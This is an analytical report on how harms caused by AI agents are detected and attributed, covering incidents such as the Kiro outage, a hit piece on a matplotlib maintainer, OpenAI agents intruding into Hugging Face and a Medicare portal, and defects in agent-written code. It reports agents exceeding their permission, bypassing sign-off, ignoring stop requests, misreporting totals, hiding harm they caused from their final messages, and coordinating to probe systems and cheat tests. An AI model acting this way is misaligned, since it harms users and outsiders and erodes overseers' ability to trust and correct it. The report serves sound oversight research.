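| Fowler (eggs) | Find cheap eggs | Card alert | Almost none | A few minutes | Agent known at once, reason for the missing confirmation unknown |
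| Yue (inbox) | Suggest emails to delete | Watching the agent's messages | Almost none | Probably about a minute | About a day, for part of the cause |
| Pash (wallet) | Make money, with freedom to send tokens | The agent's public post | Almost none | Same day | Probably a few days |
| Bird (gym) | Move him up the waitlist | The agent's message | Almost none | Probably minutes | Same conversation |
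| Removed gym member | Nothing | Unknown | Almost none | Unknown | Unknown |

Payments are easier to notice than most of what an agent does because banks and shops send the account holder their own messages, even if the agent reports nothing or reports the wrong amount. But Fowler's alert was useful mainly because he had not planned to buy anything. If he had approved the order based on Operator's figure of $19.68, an alert about an Instacart purchase would have looked normal, and he would have discovered the extra $11.75 only by comparing the amounts.

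Other actions, such as deleting email, produce no receipt. Yue noticed the deletions because she was reading the agent's messages. If she had been asleep, she would have noticed a nearly empty inbox in the morning, but she might not have noticed a few missing messages until she needed one. Although she noticed quickly, the agent kept deleting for at least two minutes after she first told it to stop.

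Receipts also arrive only after a payment has been made. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 theft in which an attacker got into a trading agent's control panel and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. The instructions sat in a queue before the agent acted on them, but nobody saw them there until about $106,200 of the cryptocurrency ether (55.5 ETH) had left the wallet.

A confirmation step would catch the error earlier. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents and added user confirmation, none of the five models they tested caused harm. Fowler and Yue had both expected to be asked first, but each setup relied on the agent to stop and ask, and it did not. That fits the configuration reading, because software outside the model could have blocked the payment or the deletion until the user agreed.

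### Harm to people who never used the agent

None of these alerts would have helped the person at the top of the gym's waitlist, who had no connection with Bird or his agent. The gym may have sent a cancellation notice, but people drop off waitlists for many ordinary reasons, and someone who doesn't get into a full class has little reason to be suspicious. A member who did complain would have needed the gym to investigate, the software company to find the request, and someone to work out that an agent had sent it. Bird could have explained immediately what had happened, but a user in his position has gained from the act and may fear the consequences of admitting it.

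Harm to outsiders could go unrecorded in this way. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which somebody must detect a harm and recognise it as an AI failure before anyone can report it. An account holder who has just watched an agent misbehave does both easily, but an outsider may do neither. The outsider's case then depends on whether the user is willing to talk about it. Short detection delays in the record can also mislead, because the user is usually the first person to notice.

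Wang and colleagues report that the people harmed in high-autonomy incidents often had no way to interact with the agent, but do not give a number. In one of their examples, a request that looked like routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the firm's system logged the export only after the data had left. In another, Amazon used independent retailers' websites to create listings for them without their knowledge, and some listings showed prices and stock that did not match the retailers' own sites.

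The gym entry in the AI Incident Database lists the removed member among those harmed. Wang and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they also complain that neither database they used records who bore the harm. But the entry lists gym members in general and OpenClaw users as well, so a researcher could not use the field to count outsiders who suffered a loss.

All four main cases became public because the user or the agent described what had happened, and none began with a complaint from an outsider. Yue's post about her inbox drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), while the removed gym member remains anonymous. This pattern is consistent with a large amount of hidden harm, but also with agents rarely harming outsiders, and one disputed story about a waitlist is not enough to show which is true.

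Some outsiders do notice quickly. PocketOS's customers found that their bookings were gone when people came to collect their cars, and a software maintainer could read the published post in which an agent attacked him. The clearest sign of a long delay comes from tests at Anthropic. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Those agents were not personal assistants, but the case shows that an organisation can be slow to notice an unauthorised agent in its systems.

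A dishonest person who used the gym's flaw would also have left the removed member unaware, but would have known what they had done. Bird knew only because his agent told him, and Operator's wrong total shows that an agent's report can be unreliable. If an agent cancelled a stranger's booking and reported only that its user now had a place, neither the user nor the stranger would know what had happened. None of the public cases here is of this kind, and it is hard to see who would report one. The company that runs the booking software could look for such cases by searching its logs for bookings that another member's account cancelled.

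## Incidents in which the cause or the operator was unclear

When an agent deleted a database or bought eggs, its user was usually there and could say whose agent it was. In the five cases below, nobody was watching, or the people who knew had reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders had to work out whether an agent was involved, who was running it and why it acted, so the table lists these three steps of attribution separately.

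| Case | Harm | Victim noticed | Agent identified | Operator identified | Cause agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon outage involving the coding agent Kiro | Mid-December 2025 | Probably the same day | Publicly, about 20 February 2026 | Never in doubt | No |
| Published attack on a software maintainer | By 12 February 2026 | Almost at once | Almost at once | Came forward later, without a name | Rests on the operator's word |
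| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 2026, over several days | By the week of 13 July | Suspected that week | 21 July | Partly |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 12 August, inside OpenAI | By 12 August inside OpenAI, 24 September publicly | No |
| Deleted Swedish television series | By 14 October 2026 | By 14 October | 14 October, wrongly | None | Human error, by 16 October |

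### An agent with an engineer's access

Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The public learned of the outage about two months later from the Financial Times. ThreatCluster's *Theregister AI Coding Tool Kiro Disrupts Amazon Web Services Operations* dates Amazon's reply to 20 February 2026.

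The newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. AWS had written an internal report on the cause but never published it. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro was supposed to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems.

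Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands, and that no customer had asked about the interruption.

Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, so the two sides may well agree on what happened and disagree only about which part to call the cause. A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro attempted it. An engineer with the same access might have tried something safer, or might have done the same. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders would need its error rates with and without those tools to check this.

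Employees told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*) that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This remedy fits the press account fairly well and suggests that the earlier sign-off rule had not covered whatever route Kiro took.

The accounts of a second incident also differ. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its own statement then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both can be true if the second event happened outside AWS, but someone who read only the statement would conclude that there was only one incident.

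The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), which an editor created in April, gives both accounts of the December outage. But its automatic classification lists "AI" as the main cause and places the event under a lack of capability or robustness. Anyone who counts incidents by that field will adopt the newspaper's version and may not learn that Amazon disputes it.

### An agent whose owner stayed anonymous

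Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) described on 12 February. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

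Shambaugh easily detected the harm because the agent sent him the link. The author also clearly presented itself, at least, as an AI agent. The post complained that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", and Willison recognised the crustacean emoji in the account's profile as a sign of OpenClaw, the program behind the inbox and gym incidents.

In his second post about the incident, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh still described the agent as "of unknown ownership", and it kept working on GitHub while nobody claimed it. The operator came forward, anonymously, only in time for Shambaugh's fourth post. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* summarises that post, reporting that the operator had run the agent on a schedule with very little supervision, using models from several providers. Each provider would therefore have held only part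 of the record, so even a cooperative one could not have reconstructed everything the agent did.

The operator's account is the best evidence that the agent wrote the attack unprompted, but it also makes the operator look least guilty. Someone who had dictated the post, or told the agent to retaliate, would have good reason to say the same. 404 Media raised a related doubt about agents in general. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, turned out to contain a lot of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour. If a person wrote the attack on Shambaugh, it was an ordinary anonymous insult and is not evidence of how agents behave.

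One news article made the record of the case less reliable. 404 Media reports that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew the article because it contained quotations that an AI had fabricated.

### Many agents from one company

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. In the week before 21 July 2026, it announced the intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, Newsday reports. It could not say whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had been undergoing an evaluation. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation.

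About a week passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI naming itself as the operator, which is short for a computer intrusion. But OpenAI was running the test, so it was in a much better position than Hugging Face to notice. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the agent had spent days hacking, and that OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). A week after naming itself, OpenAI said the incident was broader than it had first reported and had involved four accounts on four services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

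In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) says that further disclosures and outside audits described agents that had set up their own message board. The agents used it to coordinate while looking for weaknesses in other companies' systems and for ways to cheat on performance tests. Neither company had disclosed this in its first statement. The letter also cites reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures. If those reports are correct, the auditors' findings are probably incomplete.

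A message board makes the cause harder to find, because an investigator who reads one agent's record may see it follow a suggestion without learning where the suggestion came from. The board did not make responsibility harder to assign in this case, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. The concern in *Agents of Chaos* about responsibility spreading across owners and designers applies better to agents that belong to different people.

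In an earlier case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the public did not learn who operated them for about four months. Technical difficulty had little to do with the delay, because people inside the company already knew. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) dates the hijacking to May and says the company reportedly declined to disclose it. OpenAI confirmed it in September, after Reuters had found it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees admitted they had known for weeks that the swarm was targeting the wiki.

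### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the best dates of the five, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order:

1. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Other accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because of the time difference.)
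2. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
3. On 10 September, at 2.42 am, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an inbox meant for tips from the public.
4. On 11 September, at 2.12 pm, the agency's staff found the email during their daily check.
5. On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then named OpenAI publicly, which Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported on 24 September.

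The public naming came 97 days after the access. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had apparently not found the incident. It then knew for 29 days before telling the agency, and the government took the last 14 days to read the email, check it and decide what to say. Nearly half of the delay therefore came after somebody knew which system was responsible and who ran it.

OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and that the agents had reached four Australian government systems in all. The government's own inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.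 It also criticised the government because agencies had tested procedures for malicious attacks but not for unintended intrusions, and because the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The 54 days are more relevant to whether agents cause later harm. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in June. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it began that review because of a more conspicuous intrusion that Hugging Face had caught. If Hugging Face had missed that intrusion, the Medicare case might still be unknown. This is better evidence of hidden agent incidents than the reporting filter alone, though it concerns unreleased agents without the usual safeguards, and the damage was small. OpenAI said it found no sign that the model had reached patient records or deleted anything.

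People still disagree about what the agent did. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that its code sent visitors to the statistics service without asking for a login. The agent may therefore have gone where the site directed it, and the government may have been calling its own misconfiguration a hack. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs, which would probably have resolved the disagreement.

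OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which ministers released after Martin's article appeared, weakens that innocent reading. According to the email, the model read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file there, which goes beyond reading a web page. OpenAI had nothing to gain by exaggerating this. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also says that the models accessed the websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The site could still have been badly configured, as PocketOS's token was, and the agent could also have gone further than a reasonable visitor would.

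Outsiders could do some of the tracing without OpenAI's help. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records of web activity to find agents probing an Australian health institute and two American sites in May and June. It linked them to swarms that others had attributed to OpenAI, and OpenAI replied that much of what Transluce found overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Tracing agents this way is easier once investigators know what a company's agents look like from outside, but they need someone with inside records to make the first attribution.

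### A deletion that no agent carried out

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start within weeks. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim with some hedging. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already described it as disputed on 14 October.

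*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that the series was deleted through human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors have to cut the series again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) included the broadcaster's explanation by 16 October, so the false attribution stood for about two days.

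TV4 investigated its own programme, so its findings carry less weight than those of an outside inquiry would. But the mistake would embarrass TV4 and its supplier whether a person or an agent made it, so TV4 had no obvious reason to falsely blame a person. The original story was easy to believe because it closely resembled the Replit and PocketOS cases.

It is hard to say how often agents are wrongly blamed. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 agent incidents and found that sources contradicted 2 of them, including the Swedish deletion. They could not confirm another 7. This suggests that most agents in the record did what they were accused of, but 2 is a minimum, because a false report is corrected only if somebody investigates and publishes the result. TV4 had to explain a missing programme to its viewers, but a small firm that blamed its coding agent for an employee's mistake could leave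 the report uncorrected.

Questioning an agent is a poor way to check whether it caused harm. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agents confessed to more than the evidence supported. In tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, agents often omitted harm they had caused from their final messages, or denied it. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 77 of the 136 sessions where it caused harm, and GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49. An investigator who believed these two models would have wrongly cleared them in about half of those sessions.

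### What agency adds to familiar problems

Before AI agents, investigators already had to deal with borrowed credentials, anonymous culprits, large numbers of machines and witnesses with something to lose. Agents add to the first three problems.

Borrowed access can hide who did something, as the PocketOS token could have, but at Amazon it probably didn't delay anyone, because the engineers knew which tool they had started. Kiro's decision was harder to explain. AWS had a worse, 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engineers can find a bug like that in the code and fix it. But nobody had written in advance that Kiro should delete an environment, so there was no faulty line to find, and the company could truthfully describe the event as a permissions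 problem. This is roughly what Chan and colleagues predicted about systems that choose their own steps.

A person could have attacked Shambaugh anonymously just as easily, but they would know why they wrote the post. The owner of a barely supervised agent, once found, may not know why the agent wrote it, or may pretend not to, and Shambaugh can't tell which. In his case, finding the operator established who was responsible more fully than it established what caused the attack.

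The closest older comparison to a group of many agents is a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers that obey one controller. Investigators of a botnet can look for the controller's commands, but the agents on OpenAI's message board passed suggestions among themselves, so the plan may not exist in any single place. Billions of runs are also too many for people to read, which probably explains part of the 54-day delay in the Medicare case, but not all of it. OpenAI had every record it needed from the first day and started this search only after the Hugging Face incident, so earlier monitoring might have found the access much sooner. That part of the delay fits the configuration reading better than the agency reading.

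Accidental intrusions by agents are in one respect easier to solve than crimes, because the operator may come forward. A criminal running the same agents as OpenAI would have stayed quiet, but OpenAI wrote to the victim because it had kept the records and eventually had reason to disclose what they contained.

The parties' interests would distort these cases whatever software was involved. Amazon sells the tool that it says was not to blame, and the Australian government was responsible for the website it said OpenAI had hacked. Disclosure rules could shorten the part of the delay that comes from these interests, even if agents remained as poorly understood as they are now. The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, though EconoTimes'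 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this does not yet create a duty to report.

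## Defects in agent-written code that were found later

In most of the cases so far, the harm began as soon as the agent acted, but flawed code can cause harm later. An agent can deliver a program that does what the user asked but contains a flaw that has no effect until someone exploits it or a customer uses a rare feature. If agents cause delayed harm, code is one of the most likely places to find it. The delay is also easier to measure in code, because software projects usually keep a dated record of every change.

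### The Lovable apps

Lovable lets people build web apps by describing what they want. The apps often keep their data in an outside database, which the visitor's browser queries directly with a public key. The data's privacy therefore depends on row-level security, database rules that decide which rows each visitor may read or change. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, explains that if a table's rules are missing or weak, a stranger can edit the browser's request to ask for every row. On some apps a stranger could also add or alter data.

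Matt Palmer found the problem on 20 March 2025 on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing one request, he got the email addresses of about 500 users. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a script that tried the same change on the home pages of 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase. By the next day it had found inadequate rules in 170 of them, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The script probably missed some vulnerable apps because it never logged in or looked past the home page. But some of the tables it could read may have held nothing private.

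Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same flaw, extracted people's home addresses and debts, and posted about it on 14 April. Ten days later Lovable introduced a security scan, but it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule worked. On 24 May Palmer tested Linkable again and added a record that marked him as a paying customer. On 29 May, 70 days after finding the flaw, he published it as a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

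Those 70 days all came after detection, and Palmer had identified the missing rules almost at once. The delay before detection is unknown because his scan didn't record when each app went online. It is also hard to tell when the harm began, because an open table harms nobody until someone reads it, and the app works normally for its owner while a stranger copies the data.

The 170 apps are a separate case from a leak of about 18,000 user records, although news reports such as TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* sometimes mention the two together. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* attributes the leak of 18,697 records to a single educational app, in which the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in February 2026, eleven months after Palmer's scan. The worst flaw was also different. The app's access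 check was backwards, so it blocked people who had logged in and let in people who had not. The leaked records included 4,538 student accounts.

A third event, in April 2026, exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) traces the exposure to Lovable's own platform, so the event provides little evidence about the code that Lovable's AI writes for customers.

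Lovable disputes Palmer's entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. SC Media reports that Lovable took the same position after Khan's discovery. Palmer replies that many customers don't understand the rules they are supposed to set, and that the default should be safe. His argument is stronger for people who chose Lovable because they can't program.

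Default settings may have exposed data on other services too. The security firm Red Access says it found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with Lovable, Replit and two similar services, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

### Tracing a defect to the commit that caused it

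Open-source projects offer better dates because their code is kept in a repository, which stores each saved change, called a commit, with its author, date and a short message. A developer or agent often proposes a group of commits as a pull request, which the project can review before merging it into the main code.

Commit provenance is the record of who or what wrote a change. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) look for signs of agents in the account that uploaded the commit, the author's name, the author's email address, and a "co-authored-by" line in the message. For example, Devin has its own bot account, and Claude Code can add a line naming Claude as co-author. The git blame command in Git, the program that stores the history, lists the last commit that changed each line of a file.

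The standard method for tracing a defect works backwards through this history. It is often called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published *When do changes induce fixes?* in 2005. Newer tools such as *TraceVIC* (2026) tackle the same problem for security flaws. A bug that Liu and colleagues describe in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, can serve as an example:

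1. Start from the fix. A maintainer of Firecrawl repaired a function that crashed whenever a program called it.
2. Find the lines that the fix changed. The maintainer removed an argument called "cache", which the function used without ever defining it.
3. In the version just before the fix, find the commit that last changed those lines. That commit was fb99747.
4. Check the commit for signs of an agent. Its author was Devin.
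5. Subtract the dates. The fix came 42 days after Devin's commit, the same interval as from 1 June to 13 July.

The bug did no harm until somebody called the function, and then someone had to notice the crash, find the cause and write the repair. The method gives the total time for all four stages, so the 42 days are not a detection delay.

Other defects in the same study lasted anywhere from hours to more than a year. Maintainers fixed a badly handled error in ArchiveBox within hours and an unused variable in Stirling-PDF the next day. A constant that Copilot left undefined in Intel's librealsense went unfixed for three weeks. In December 2024 Devin wrote a web request with no time limit, which can make a program wait forever, and it was still in the code when the researchers checked in 2026.

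Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* takes flaws listed in public security advisories and traces them from their fixes back to the commits that may have introduced them. If a commit has an agent's signature, a language model checks whether it introduced the flaw. From May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the project scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 flaws to AI-written code, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace from, so the 78 are about 0.7% of those it could trace.

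The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The rise may not mean that agents' code was getting worse, because agents were also writing much more of it. Liu and colleagues found a sharp increase in labelled AI commits from mid-2025.

### What breaks the trace

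Tracing a faulty line back to an agent through the commit works only if the commit is marked as the agent's. OpenAI's Codex opened 87% of the 932,791 agent pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset used in several of these studies. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry any marker. The rest appear under the developer's own login. A researcher who has the original pull request can often recognise Codex from the branch name, but one who starts from a faulty line and finds the commit sees only the developer's login.

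This also distorts comparisons between products. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Claude Code appears most often among the Georgia Tech cases, but defects are easier to trace to an agent that signs its work than to one that doesn't.

Agents can also get too much credit or blame when pull requests labeled as theirs contain code that people wrote. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent alone wrote the substantive changes in 67% of them, agents and people both contributed in 22%, and people alone wrote the substantive changes in 6%. The history of the remaining 5% was unclear.

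Merging can remove the evidence that an agent wrote code. Many projects squash a pull request, combining its commits into one, and the combined commit may name only the person who merged it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) lists possible signs of an agent, including labels that survive squashing and instruction files for agents in the repository. The instruction files are weaker evidence because they show that a team uses an agent but not which lines it wrote. Georgia Tech SSLab tries to recover the original commits from GitHub.

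Later edits by people can hide the origin of an agent's mistake. If a developer renames a variable in an agent's faulty line, git blame will show the developer's commit instead of the agent's, and the measured delay will start at the rename instead of the original mistake. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows how common such changes are. Half the lines in 120 TypeScript projects were deleted within 3.0 years, but the figure falls to 1.3 years if moves and edits are counted along with deletions.

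Some defects consist of missing code, which is hard to trace with git blame because a repair that only adds lines leaves no old line to look up. In librealsense, for example, the repair added a definition that Copilot had left out. The missing access rules in the Lovable apps would be hard to trace for the same reason, even if the apps' histories were public. A log made while the agent ran could help in some of these cases, but few public projects have one.

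Most of these problems hide agents' involvement, so Georgia Tech SSLab calls its count a "strict lower bound." But it also warns that the results may contain errors, and flaws wrongly attributed to agents would inflate the count.

### How often agents' code is defective

Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits labelled as AI-written in 6,299 repositories. They checked the code before and after each commit with static analysis, which looks for problems without running the program. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, with rates from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Most problems only made the code harder to maintain, but 6% could make a program fail and 4.7% were security weaknesses. The researchers checked a sample of the problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

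Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21% for problems less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that projects remove most problems early and leave the rest for a long time, though the older and newer commits may differ in other ways. Someone can also remove a problem without noticing it, by deleting the whole file. The study did not examine human-written commits, so we can't tell from these figures whether defects last longer in agent-written code than in human-written code.

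*SWE-chat* (2026) collected real sessions with coding agents. Static analysis found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 where people worked alone. The sessions were not a controlled experiment, and people may vibe-code different projects from those they write by hand. Still, the low rate for shared work suggests that the amount of human involvement matters more than whether an agent took part.

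Even at these rates, most individual changes could be harmless. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that nobody had discussed and found that 98.5% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A project that accepts thousands of such changes could still end up with many flaws from the other 1.5%.

Passing functional tests is poor evidence that code is secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 186 programming tasks in which security mattered, without any security guidance. Of the solutions by Claude 4 Sonnet that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure. This figure is not a rate for ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks where mistakes were likely and the model is now well out of date. It does show how a program can work when delivered and leak data later. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin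 and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that acceptance by a project isn't a reliable sign of quality either.

### Do agents' defects surface later than people's?

Three studies compared code written by agents with code written by people in the same projects over time: Takerngsaksiri and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues; and Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026).

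| Study | Agent sample | Human sample | Follow-up | Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 pull requests | 4,063 pull requests | 30 days | Pull requests that needed a confirmed fix | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 1,470 pull requests | 1,332 pull requests | At least 5 months | Later changes that were bug fixes | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Sawada and colleagues | 508 files | 508 files | At least 6 months | Later changes that were bug fixes | 11.7% | 16.8% |

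Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each one repaired the original change. Within the same repositories, the odds that a change needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. But fixes to agents' changes came no later than fixes to people's, and for both groups, about half of the fixes made in the first 30 days came in the first week.

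Sawada and colleagues found 181 bug fixes to the agents' files and 284 to the people's, which seems to contradict the other study's higher defect rate for agent-written code. But the two studies measured different things. Sawada and colleagues examined only newly created files and counted every later bug fix, including fixes to code that someone else had added since. They also had to exclude Codex, which had the highest rate of confirmed fixes in the other study.

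*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company that told its staff to double their output. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request, developers there were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. After allowing for this extra activity, the researchers found no significant increase in bug fixes. The check was rough because they did not know whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier pull request.

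Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code until the end of 2025 and looked for any change, whether or not it repaired a defect. In the first two weeks, people changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as human-written ones. After 90 days, the rate for agents' lines was about 35% lower. However, the overall difference between agents' and human-written lines was not statistically significant when the researchers weighted every line equally instead of every pull request.

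Code that nobody changes may be sound, or it may contain defects that nobody has found. Sawada and colleagues note that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may never run in practice. Rahman and colleagues reasoned that if defects in agent-written code were surfacing late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to that code. The share was only slightly larger, and they saw "no sign" of this pattern. Their result is useful evidence against a large delay within several months, but it can't rule out defects that were still hidden when the study ended.

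The change history gives some support to the visibility reading for ordinary bugs in popular open-source projects. Agents may introduce more defects, but people don't seem to take longer to find those that appear in the first weeks. This result may not apply to a small business that built its app with Lovable and has no maintainer to review the code. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has fixed, because they have no fix to trace in the change history.

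Security flaws remain the defects most likely to be found late, since they need not interfere with normal use. A person can forget an access rule just as an agent can, and either omission can go unnoticed until an outsider finds it. Agents could still lengthen the delay if their users never read the code, and a bad default can repeat the same omission across hundreds of apps. In both cases, a human review or a safer default could shorten the delay.

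Most of the agent-written code in these studies is also too new to settle the question. The pull requests in AIDev date from 2025, while Gurov found that half of all lines last three years or more. A fair test would compare how long security flaws took to find in human-written and agent-written code of the same age. The Georgia Tech method could supply much of the data if researchers also dated the human commits it currently sets aside.

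## Failures that went unnoticed in a continuously running agent

News stories leave out failures that nobody noticed, and the repair dates in a project's history cover only bugs that someone fixed. To find the rest, someone has to review everything one agent does and record what went wrong, however dull. The operator of one personal assistant did this for eight weeks in spring 2026 and published the results.

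The assistant runs on OpenClaw, the program involved in the inbox and gym incidents, and has been in constant use since March 2026. Using language models from eight providers, about 40 scheduled jobs search for new research papers, summarise notes and send digests to the user's phone. By the end of the eight weeks, the operator had 4,286 tests of the code and 827 checks of the system's rules and settings.

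The operator wrote a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong and why, for each of 22 incidents. Each incident had to include a silent failure, during which every automatic check passes. Two or three cases were borderline because an alert arrived but didn't identify a usable cause.

Many of the failures were mundane. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026), the operator's own account, describes a new daily job that never ran because nobody had added it to the computer's schedule, which the user noticed 48 hours later. In April, phone notifications had failed for three days while all 692 tests in place at the time passed. Wu traced this to schedule entries that didn't load the system's settings, so messages went to a placeholder phone number.

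The operator sorted the 22 incidents into five classes:

- Platform quirks are behaviours of the computer or operating system that the code did not allow for.
- Mistaken assumptions are built into the design. One program found the title in a model's answer by counting lines, so when the model left out a line, every later field was wrong.
- Swallowed errors are ones that a program discards or strips of detail. An evening digest failed for two days with the message "Bad Gateway", when the real cause was a used-up quota.
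- Fabrications turn an error into plausible text. There were four.
- Omissions are forgotten operational steps, together with cases in which the diagnostic tools were themselves faulty. There were eight, the most of any class.

### An error message that became industry news

The most striking fabrication began with one bad character.

1. Every night, a job sent about 290 notes to a language model in batches, then asked a model to find connections among the results.
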